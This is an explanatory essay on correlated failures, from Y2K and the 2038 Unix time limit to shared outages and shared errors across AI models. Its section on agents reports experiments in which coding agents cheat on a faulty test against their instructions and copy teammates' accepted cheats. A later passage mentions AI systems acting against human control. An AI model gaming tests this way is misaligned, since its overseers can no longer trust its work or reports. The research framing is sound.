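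The research institute RAND asked whether the effort had been justified. *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Mussington, 2002) drew on existing literature, interviews and a workshop of people who had taken part in the repairs. It described the debate over Y2K as continuing and mainly recommended more research on complex systems. A National Academies study of the US Air Force suggested that the lack of catastrophe had discouraged analysis, because many people outside computing now regarded Y2K as a hoax.

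Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, saw the response to Y2K as an example of the precautionary principle, which means acting against a possible danger before scientists are certain how serious it is. They found it odd that governments and corporations had embraced the principle for Y2K, since many of them routinely opposed it on environmental questions such as global warming. On this view, a quiet outcome does not show that the decision to make repairs was wrong, any more than a year without a fire shows that buying insurance was a mistake. The cost of the repairs still matters, though, and Phillimore and Davison noted how little anyone had discussed it.

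In *Approaching Midnight*, the historian Loeb (2023) revisits what programmers, politicians and community groups knew at the time. He rejects the "condescension of hindsight" that treats Y2K as little more than a technology panic. In an interview for KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), he said that when people do what is needed to prevent a crisis, others often remember it as a joke.

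Better records could have reduced that risk. Thousands of organisations had tested their systems before repairing them, and the results would have shown how many faults were serious, how many were trivial and how much finding them had cost. Most kept these results private, and the public bodies that might have collected them closed within three months of the rollover.

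## Date failures left for later: 2020 and 2038

When the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem disbanded in February 2000, it left a list of unfinished work. Owners still had to replace temporary patches with permanent repairs, deal with less important systems they had postponed, and correct the clocks that organisations abroad had turned back. Windowed programs might fail as their pivot years approached. The committee also mentioned that the clocks in some Unix operating systems would exceed the largest number they could store in 2038, but it did not expect "pervasive problems" that year.

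### Reading 2020 as 1920

A windowing rule with a pivot year of 20 postponed the original fault by 20 years. A program using this rule read 19 as 2019 but 20 as 1920, so it worked correctly until 31 December 2019 and read the next day as 1 January 1920. If it was calculating how long a customer had owed money since 2019, it got 1920 - 2019 = -99 years instead of 1.

A low pivot kept more old dates usable, so choosing 20 was less short-sighted than it looks. A pension program could still handle anyone born since 1920, whereas a pivot of 50 would have made it misread every birth year before 1950. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* (2020) describes a smaller version, in which a programmer gives up 1900 and 1901 to gain 2000 and 2001. The same trade can be made for ten or 20 years.

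Any program that still used this rule in 2020 must have started misreading the current year. Showing that the rule caused a particular failure is much harder, and the best-documented failure of January 2020 probably had a different cause.

On 1 January 2020, parking meters in New York stopped accepting credit cards. New York City DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020) reported that the city had about 14,000 meters and that the fault also affected dozens of other American cities, including Washington, Austin and Las Vegas. Drivers could still pay with coins or a phone app. The manufacturer, Flowbird, supplied a fix immediately, but crews had to reconfigure the meters on site. By 3 January they had repaired just over 1,750, and the city expected the work to take until the following Thursday.

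Flowbird blamed an anti-fraud setting that, in the version of its statement quoted by NBC New York (2020), disabled card payments "beyond January 1, 2020". The city said the payment software had an end date that nobody had updated, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Parking meters fail across New York City due to 2020 software issue* (2020). Both explanations fit an expiry date that somebody had entered rather than a rule for choosing the century. News reports still called the failure a Y2K bug, though Sophos cautioned that nobody really knew.

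In a January 2020 forum post, Martyn Thomas pointed to a software product that needed an update to avoid a Y2K-style fault, and said only that the cause "might" be an expired window. The product was newer than 2000, so for that to be the cause, its programmers would have had to reuse an older library (a collection of ready-made code). An old repair could plausibly get into new software this way, but Thomas did not claim to have traced it.

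### Repairs that nobody replaced

The owner of a windowed program has no reason to change it until the window ends. Replacing it costs money and may introduce new errors, and the owner can put that off for years at no cost. By the time the window ends, somebody else may be in charge.

Many owners also stopped keeping track of their software. Ten years after the rollover, the Gartner analyst Dale Vecchio told InfoWorld that once the danger had passed, organisations "went back to the same lack of knowledge" about what they were running. Many had replaced their own programs with commercial packages whose workings they could not see, and the people who understood the remaining old programs were nearing retirement. Bill Roth, who had worked at Sun Microsystems in 1999, thought the Y2K threat was overblown but still concluded that systems last longer than people expect.

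### A counter that runs out in 2038

The 2038 problem comes from a different way of storing time. Unix counts the seconds since midnight UTC on 1 January 1970. C programs store this count in the data type `time_t`, and much software outside Unix now uses the same method.

Unix's designers knew that its time counter would run out. An early version counted sixtieths of a second, which would have filled the counter in less than three years. In *Forward to the Past*, Umbelino (2026) quotes Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of C, recalling that they wanted something "not going to overflow for a while".

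For decades the counter usually had 32 bits. One bit shows whether the number is negative, which leaves 31 for its size. The counter can therefore reach at most 2³¹ - 1, or 2,147,483,647 seconds, which is just over 68 years. Adding one more second changes the sign bit, and the counter jumps to its lowest value.

| Actual time (UTC) | Seconds since 1970 | Number in the counter | Date the program reads |
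|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2038, 03:14:07 | 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | 19 January 2038, 03:14:07 |
| 19 January 2038, 03:14:08 | 2,147,483,648 | -2,147,483,648 | 13 December 1901, 20:45:52 |

A program that compares times on either side of this point puts them in the wrong order. One that subtracts them may calculate that a one-second operation took minus 136 years. As with Y2K, software that handles future dates reaches the limit early. A program that stored the last payment of a 30-year mortgage in this form would have failed on loans made after 19 January 2008.

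A 64-bit counter solves the 2038 problem because each extra bit doubles the range. The 32 added bits extend it from 68 years to about 292 billion years. Most current computers already count time with 64 bits.

### Where 32-bit times remain

Changing the counter has the same difficulty as field expansion, because the longer number doesn't fit in the old space. A compiled program and the libraries it uses must use the same sizes, in bytes, for the values they exchange. Programmers call this shared convention an application binary interface, or ABI. If a library starts sending eight-byte times to a program built to receive four-byte ones, the program may misread the time and whatever follows it, so both need to be rebuilt together.

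Rebuilding a program also does not change the data it has already stored. Debian, a Linux-based operating system, used to record logins in files with too little room for times after 2038. According to Debian's *Issues to be aware of for trixie*, the developers of the login-recording tools did not want to change the file formats, so Debian dropped the old commands and offered replacements. Umbelino lists databases, network protocols and the software inside devices as other places that still use time formats too short for dates after 2038. A 64-bit computer can still fail if it runs an old 32-bit program or reads an old file.

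Other counters have different limits. Most of the dates below come from *The last time* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. The GPS date comes from the Epochalypse Project, a volunteer group that works on these faults.

| System | What it counts | When the count runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Network Time Protocol, which sets computers' clocks over a network | Seconds since 1900, in 32 bits | 7 February 2036 |
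| Unix time, signed 32-bit | Seconds since 1970 | 19 January 2038 |
| GPS week number | Weeks, in 10 bits | 20 November 2038 |
| HFS+, a file system | Seconds since 1904, in 32 bits | February 2040 |
| Unix time, unsigned 32-bit | Seconds since 1970, with no negative numbers | 7 February 2106 |

The GPS week count has already restarted twice, in 1999 and 2019, so receivers have to use other information to work out which block of 1,024 weeks they are in.

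### Linux and Debian

Programmers have already done much of the central work for 2038. Arnd Bergmann, who led much of it for Linux, told the Linux kernel mailing list in January 2020 that version 5.6 of the kernel, the core of the operating system, should be the first release that could support a 32-bit system beyond 2038. His main condition was that all software running on the kernel also had to use 64-bit times.

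The GNU C library, which most Linux programs use to get the time, added an option in version 2.34 that lets 32-bit programs handle dates after January 2038. Adopting the option was harder than adding it. A 2022 message to Debian developers noted that using it would mean rebuilding virtually everything.

Debian's developers found `time_t` in 6,429 of their 35,960 software packages, or 18%, according to slides from a Debian conference. They then had to work out which libraries would become incompatible with the programs that used them. Langasek (2024) announced in February that the change involved renaming more than 1,200 library packages, so that a program built for the old version could not load the new one by mistake.

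Debian 13 now uses 64-bit times on every type of processor it supports except i386, the old 32-bit PC, according to its release notes (Debian, 2025). Owners of the affected 32-bit ARM machines must still rebuild any software they got from outside Debian and check it for "possibly silent data loss".

Debian deliberately left out i386. People mainly keep it to run old programs that nobody can rebuild, and Debian's developers reasoned that changing the interface would immediately break those programs (Debian, 2023). The choice was sensible, but it leaves the 2038 limit in the oldest software, which is the most likely to have lost its source code. Debian advises owners of i386 machines to reinstall them as 64-bit systems where they can, or retire them.

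Bergmann said in a 2025 talk that 32-bit systems are obsolete for any new product and worth supporting only for existing hardware and software, according to *The future of 32-bit support in the kernel* (Corbet, 2025). His slides, *32-bit Linux in 2025 and beyond* (Bergmann, 2025), still list 2038-compatible programs among the "pain points".

### Fuel gauges and other devices

Equipment is in a worse state than servers and desktop computers. In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about monitors that petrol stations use to measure the fuel in their tanks. Its *Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink LX4 Devices* (2025) says the monitors cannot handle Unix times beyond a certain point, and that an attacker who changes the clock could disable one. Dover had released a corrected version.

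A month later, CISA's *Veeder-Root TLS4B Automatic Tank Gauge System* (2025) described a similar gauge whose clock will reset to 1901 on 19 January 2038. Users would then be unable to log in or see past records, and the fault would disrupt leak detection. Veeder-Root promised a repair but did not yet have one. CISA knew of no attacks that used either fault.

Pedro Umbelino, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, reported both faults. He argues that 2038 is already a security problem because attackers can trigger the fault early by sending devices false time signals. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* reports that he has confirmed effects on cars, routers, printers, televisions and alarms. He suspects that power plants, trains and satellites are also affected but has not confirmed it.

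A wrong date can also do more damage now than in 2000. Devices prove their identity to one another with digital certificates that are valid only between certain dates. Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now* points out that a device whose clock has gone back to 1901 will generally reject valid certificates. It would lose most of its connections even if its main program handled dates correctly.

Umbelino has tried to count vulnerable machines over the internet. Of about 200,000 time servers that returned enough detail to classify, almost 60% ran 32-bit operating systems. He also found around 500,000 devices using Boa, a small web server for routers, cameras and industrial controls that almost always runs on 32-bit systems. Both figures estimate exposure from the type of system rather than count observed failures. The time servers that return these details may also be older than average.

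Umbelino's comparison with Y2K is less convincing. He writes that 50 million systems were connected to the internet in 1999 and more than 30 billion are today, over 600 times as many. But most of the mainframes and controllers that needed Y2K repairs would not have been in the 1999 figure, and most of today's devices may have no fault. He also cites a forecast that 32-bit designs will have 44% of the market in 2026. But a 32-bit processor can use 64-bit times if its software supports them, and many small controllers never need the date.

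Repair time is a better reason for concern. Umbelino estimates that replacing 50,000 tank gauges would take three to six years and cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion, or $20,000 to $36,000 each, because each job needs permits, scarce technicians and an inspection. Dover delivered its repair as a download, so many owners may avoid most of that cost, though not those whose supplier no longer exists.

### Why 2038 has no Koskinen

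Nobody is running a campaign for 2038 like the Y2K campaign of 1998 and 1999. The Epochalypse Project, which Umbelino founded with the security researcher Trey Darley, depends on volunteers. It collects examples of faults, works on safe ways to test for them, and asks people not to run a test unless they are sure it won't affect others. It can't require anyone to report progress, as the White House budget office did, or send examiners into a company.

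Most of this is probably because the date is still far off. In December 2026, 2038 is a little over 11 years away. Y2K was equally far away in late 1988, almost five years before de Jager's article and more than nine before Clinton created the President's Council. The work on 2038 is early by comparison, since Linux developers had the kernel ready 18 years ahead.

Routine replacement also removes much of the danger without a campaign. Around October 2012, 64-bit machines overtook 32-bit ones among Debian users who share their statistics, and only about 3% of those users' systems are now 32-bit. Most phones and laptops in use today will be gone by 2038. But the programmers who left out the century also expected somebody to replace their software in time, and the Epochalypse Project says many affected devices are designed to run for 10 to 30 years, so a controller installed in 2025 could easily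 still be working in 2038.

In the 1990s, rejected credit cards showed ordinary businesses that the Y2K fault was real. The 2038 limit has caused few such failures, although some long-range calculations have used dates beyond it for years. Like the lack of trouble in 1999, this scarcity of failures is better evidence about business software, which often stores calendar dates or uses longer counters, than about a fuel gauge that reads only the current time.

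Some people blame Y2K's reputation. Thomas wrote in 2020 that many who had worked on it were angry that others took their success as proof "that there wasn't a problem". Umbelino writes that a senior Slovenian official lost his job after the quiet rollover because people accused him of exaggerating. Even the APNIC post, written for network engineers, calls Y2K a "non-event" and says there was not much COBOL in 1999, which seems to conflict with Rao's estimate of 180 billion lines.

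It is hard to tell how much this reputation matters. The Senate committee expected the opposite effect, because the publicity had made people aware of other dangerous dates. The APNIC post is critical of Y2K but still recommends that operators move to 64-bit times well in advance. A bad reputation may matter more later, when someone has to ask a legislature or a board for money.

Even without Y2K's reputation, few people would have a strong reason to pay for 2038 repairs. The Epochalypse Project notes that whoever repairs a system bears the cost while everyone connected to it benefits, and that much of the affected software is free and has no clear owner. The same was partly true of Y2K, but lawsuits, regulators and a close deadline gave managers their own reasons to act.

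The committee's second reason for its calm forecast about 2038 was that Y2K came from a habit shared by programmers everywhere, whereas the later date failures came from the limits of particular software systems. That distinction has proved accurate for repair, since programmers had to find each two-digit year separately, but Linux developers could correct one kernel and let others rebuild on it. It was a poor guide to how far the fault would spread, because manufacturers later put Unix-like software and C libraries into televisions, cars and fuel gauges.

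Knowing about a date problem has not always led to fixing it either. In September 1999, the developers of the Boa web server wrote on their Y2K page that the year 2000 was irrelevant to their software, but that 2038 was a date to worry about on 32-bit computers. Boa's last official version came out in 2005.

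## How AI systems can fail together

Companies now reuse AI much as manufacturers reused the code that contains the 2038 limit. Most businesses that use a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text and computer code, rent one from a provider instead of training their own. A fault in the model, or in the provider's computers, can therefore affect thousands of otherwise unrelated products.

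Correlated failure, in which many systems fail because of a shared cause, could happen to AI in at least four ways. Many customers may rely on one model or provider, models from different companies may make the same mistakes, and a single update may reach every machine at once. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, may also copy faulty behaviour from one another.

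Suppose ten services each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten depend on one component that fails on 1% of days, they fail together on 1% of days.

| Cause of the failures | Chance that one service fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One failure in 1,000 comes from a shared fault | About 1% | About 0.001% |
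| All from a shared component | 1% | 1% |

Each service is equally reliable in all three cases, so no one could see the risk of joint failure from one service's record alone. Even a rare shared fault makes joint failure far more likely than it would be if the services failed independently.

### Many customers, one provider

On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. Outages are common, but it was unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in 34 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

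The three outages may have been a coincidence, and nothing made public at the time confirmed a common cause. But SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies evidently depended on the Memphis centre too. A customer who keeps one AI service as a backup for another may not know whether both run in the same building.

Businesses also run their software in shared data centres. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the power to one of Google's London data centres. The outage disrupted banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Google partly blamed faulty logic in a programmable controller, the same kind of device that Kraft had checked for date faults in its factories.

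### One update for every machine

The best-known failure caused by a single update came from CrowdStrike's security software and did not involve AI. The software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty file that its own checking program had passed. The software tried to read a 21st value where there were only 20, and the computers crashed.

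Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The fault still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran essential services. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Unlike the owners of systems with Y2K faults, CrowdStrike's customers had no warning.

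A fault in an update can also stay hidden for months. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's online email service failed, disrupting businesses and government agencies in more than 70 countries. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that courts delayed cases and British pharmacists warned of slower prescriptions. Some features of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, also stopped working because they needed data from users' mailboxes. Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage. Organisations that ran the email software on their own computers were unaffected.

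Microsoft blamed an email outage on a defect introduced in a July update (Slashdot, *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix*, 2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect did no harm until three ordinary events coincided. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the email system's gateway servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Parts of the software then blocked one another while waiting for the same resource, a problem a Microsoft executive called "lock contention" (quoted in Kelly, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

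When some servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the others. Capacity was already down by 14%, so each remaining server had about 16% more work (1 ÷ 0.86) even without the extra Teams traffic. If half the servers fail, each of the others has to handle twice its usual load. More than 80% of the affected gateway servers eventually stopped responding. A Y2K tester could reproduce the trigger by setting a clock forward, but Microsoft's testers would have had to think of this combination of conditions.

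Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had a fault in February 2026 that more closely resembled the two-digit year problem. A clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, much as older programs had treated 99 as the end of a file. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, according to Haranas, and the disruption lasted six hours.

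None of these updates changed an AI model, but a provider that replaces a model can change the behaviour of every product built on it, unless customers can keep using the old version.

### Different models, the same mistakes

A second provider helps during an outage but gives little protection against wrong answers if its model makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance.

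Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models might choose the same ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by measuring how strongly other models agreed on wrong answers to each question. The 38 models tested still shared more errors on average than this would predict.

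Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing.

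In a simulation of hiring, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% received none. Shared errors probably don't explain the whole difference, because the employers were all filling the same job and some applicants must have been unsuitable for it.

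Later research mostly measures shared errors with a correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. For a group of n models whose errors have an average correlation of r, a common formula estimates how many independent models would provide as much information:

```
equivalent number = n / (1 + (n - 1) * r)
```

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model could pick the better of two answers. Each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about 4.8%, more than seven times as many.

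Other studies have found similar overlap in other tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts on 568 questions, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that interpret images.

| Source | Systems | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
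| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges built from five smaller models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | A group of 30 small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 image models | 0.53 between model families, 0.67 within them | 2.9, by another formula |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2, from the formula above |

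Adding more models soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.59, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than about 1.7 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.59).

These numbers measure the judges' independence, not their accuracy. A majority vote of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was right on 93% of pairs, compared with 60% for the ten judges built from smaller models. Few customers would give up that much accuracy to get more varied judges.

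The overlap also depends on the task. Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between their errors on 62 other tasks. The average correlation for several other models in the same comparison was 0.90. Forecasting may exaggerate the similarity, since a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research that used different questions.

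Choosing models that differ from one another seems to make them less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou measured how similar pairs of models were by compressing their writing together, since texts that share patterns compress better. The most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar ones. Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to a group of six leading ones, which raised the group's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

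### How cheating spread among agents

Models that behave well alone may behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests required a wrong answer. An agent could honestly fail that test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer, which its instructions forbade.

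When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 and 16 and let them read a record of their teammates' work, with each solution marked accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Further experiments showed that much of this increase came from a sentence telling agents that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

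Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The record had shown them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Acceptance also mattered. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

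Cheating did not always carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessor had not seen a cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

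These experiments show that an agent's behaviour when working alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team. They don't show how often such cheating happens in real companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test. About 80% of the agents, including all those in the large networks, were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents in those networks therefore shared a model as well as copying each other's behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a network of mixed models might have behaved better.

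### From an outage to a collapse

After the outages of 2024 and 2026, providers restored most services within hours or a few days. Researchers have measured shared errors mainly in tests, where a wrong answer harms nobody. A systemic collapse, in which failures spread until banks or other essential services stop working across a whole economy, is still a forecast.

Financial authorities have mostly described possible failures. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It also worried that AI trading systems might all react the same way during a crisis, and that firms might come to depend on a few providers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring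 AI. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee criticised the country's financial authorities for waiting to see what would happen.

It is reasonable to worry less about correlated failure because customers can turn to competing providers, and companies replace their models so often that a fault has little time to become entrenched. Many AI products can also switch models with much less work than it took to abandon the two-digit year. The differences between Claude and GPT models in Vaid's experiments suggest that competition has preserved some useful variety.

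Competition to build accurate models may also make them more alike, if Kim and colleagues are right that accurate models share more errors. Frequent replacement removes old faults but can introduce new ones everywhere, as Microsoft's July update did. Switching providers during an outage also requires spare capacity. If a provider with 40% of the market failed and all its customers moved, its rivals would have to handle 67% more work than usual (100 ÷ 60), and some might fail too.

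Customers will at least notice an outage and look for another provider. But, like the hospitals that used PathLAN, they may not notice a wrong answer, especially if they check it with a second model that makes the same mistake.

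## Which Y2K lessons carry over to AI

The people who organised Y2K repairs knew what the fault was, when it would occur and how to fix it. With AI, much depends on whether a failure spreads through one provider, one update, mistakes that different models share, or agents that copy one another. The table also includes the replacement of old cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. That job became more urgent in December 2026, and it shares only some features with Y2K.

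| Feature | Y2K | Replacing old cryptography | Correlated AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 1 January 2000 | Official targets, but no known date of danger | Only when a provider schedules a change |
| Known cause | Two-digit years | Weaknesses in shared mathematics | Usually clear after an outage, unclear for shared wrong answers |
| Known repair | Several methods | New standards, which may need replacing in turn | Good for outages and updates, partial for shared errors and copied behaviour |
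| Testable in advance | Mostly, by setting clocks forward | Owners can test the new software, but not how long it will stay secure | Good for outages, poor for wrong answers |
| No adversary | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Stable systems | Yes, once owners banned changes | Mostly | No |
| Shared incentives across countries | Strong | Mixed | Strong for outages, weaker for the most powerful models |
| Visible completion | Yes, within months | Partly, by counting converted systems | No |

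### Deadline, cause and repair

The fixed date let Y2K managers plan backwards from it. GAO could ask agencies to finish repairs by mid-1998 because it knew how many months of testing would remain. AI customers get similar notice only when a provider announces that it will replace or withdraw a model.

A vague deadline is a poor substitute for a fixed date. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital manager can't work back from "months" to the week when testing must start. If no large attack comes by summer 2027, nobody will know whether the warning was wrong or early.

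Programmers also agreed on what caused Y2K errors. Engineers can usually explain an AI outage afterwards, as OpenAI did when it blamed a routing error. But when two models give the same wrong answer, nobody can point to a faulty line of code. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happened, but their measurements do not show how to remove the errors.

The repairs differ in the same way. A customer can prepare for an outage by arranging a second provider, and a supplier can send an update to a few machines before sending it to millions. But shared errors have no equivalent of date windowing. Choosing more varied models only reduces them, just as warnings from honest agents only reduced cheating in Vaid's networks.

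### Testing, attackers and changing systems

A Y2K tester had about five dates to try. Microsoft's email failure in November 2026 happened because three ordinary events coincided. An engineer who listed 100 such events would have 161,700 groups of three to test.

Companies can rehearse an outage without knowing what might cause it. They can deliberately cut off a model and see which services stop. Wrong answers are harder to test for, because testers can check only questions whose answers they already know.

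Test results also go out of date faster now. In late 1999 many agencies banned changes to systems they had tested, but AI providers replace their models often, and a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. A customer could keep using the tested version, but only until the provider withdrew it.

Y2K repair teams did not face an adversary that could react to their fixes. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI system works against human control. An accident stops once somebody breaks the links that spread it, so an automatic circuit breaker, like the trading halts on stock markets, may be enough. An adversary adapts to each countermeasure, so officials need to plan a series of progressively stronger ones.

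Human attackers also adapt, and they can choose when to attack. They would have little reason to pick a quiet holiday weekend with technicians on duty, like the rollover. Attackers also make it harder to share information. In 1999 an industry could publish a list of faulty controllers with little risk that anyone would misuse it, but attackers can use a published trick for defeating a popular AI model until the provider corrects the model.

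The outages and shared errors that researchers have studied so far mostly had no attacker behind them, so in this respect they resemble Y2K.

### Who gains from cooperating

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IY2KCC) gave two reasons why countries cooperated so well: Y2K threatened all of them, and each depended on neighbours that might not be ready. No country stood to gain from the failure of another's banks.

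Countries have reasons to help one another avoid AI outages, similar to their reasons for cooperating on Y2K. But they have less reason to share what they know about their most powerful models, because these models can give them an economic or military advantage.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that preparing for AI failures benefits everyone a little, while the company that slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the cost. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people could contribute money to prevent a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough.

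Companies had a clearer target for Y2K than they have for AI, since they could list their systems and count how many still needed repair. AI companies disagree about how much risk is acceptable, let alone how much preparation would be enough. This uncertainty can discourage companies from contributing. If ten players must raise $100 between them, each can see that a fair share is $10. But if the target could be anywhere from $50 to $150, a player who pays $10 may be wasting it, and may expect the others to hold back for the same reason.

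Y2K also had a visible end. By the spring of 2000 the organisers could see that essential services had survived, so they could close their offices. Even the 2038 problem has a date after which owners will know whether their repairs worked. A company can count how many of its AI services have a backup, but there is no date after which it will know that its models have stopped sharing errors.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

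Websites, banks and software makers protect data with a few standard methods, which rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers expect large quantum computers to eventually solve some of these problems, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued replacements, called post-quantum standards.

On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding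 their methods. They had planned to switch their own systems in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

AI poses much the same risk of correlated failure as Y2K did. In the Y2K case, programmers who had never met followed the same standards, so their programs had the same weaknesses.

The work is similar too. The NSA (2026), which is responsible for protecting the US government's most sensitive networks, told the networks' operators to list where they use cryptography, assess the risks and decide what to replace first. This is close to the assessment phase that GAO described in 1997. The NSA also warned that some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase, which was a common problem with embedded systems during Y2K remediation. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests larger versions of some old methods for systems that can't switch yet. These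 would postpone full replacement, much as date windowing did.

An executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) set up a program similar to the Y2K effort that John Koskinen led. Each federal agency had 30 days to name an official to lead the change. The White House budget office and the National Cyber Director coordinate the work, other agencies help private companies in their sectors to plan, and the State Department encourages foreign governments to follow. By March 2027 the government must describe the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", which lists the cryptography in a product in a form that software can check automatically.

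Nobody knows the real deadline. The official dates are choices, and they differ by up to eight years. Some come from TechRadar's *The quantum countdown*. The earliest, in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026), is when Google Chrome will stop accepting certain older keys from the organisations that vouch for websites.

| Date set by | What it covers | Date | Source |
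|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Certain older keys that vouch for websites | 15 March 2027 | Johnson |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 | Anthropic |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 | TechRadar |
| US government | Exchange of secret keys in important civilian federal systems | End of 2030 | Federal Register |
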